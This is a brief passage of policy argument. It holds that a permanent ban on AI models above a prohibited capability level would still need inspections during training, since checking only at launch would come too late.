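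Reviews would also be needed under a permanent ban. Developers could still train models below the prohibited level, and somebody would have to check whether an unfinished model was approaching it. If inspectors waited until launch, a developer could already have built a system that the law was meant to prevent.
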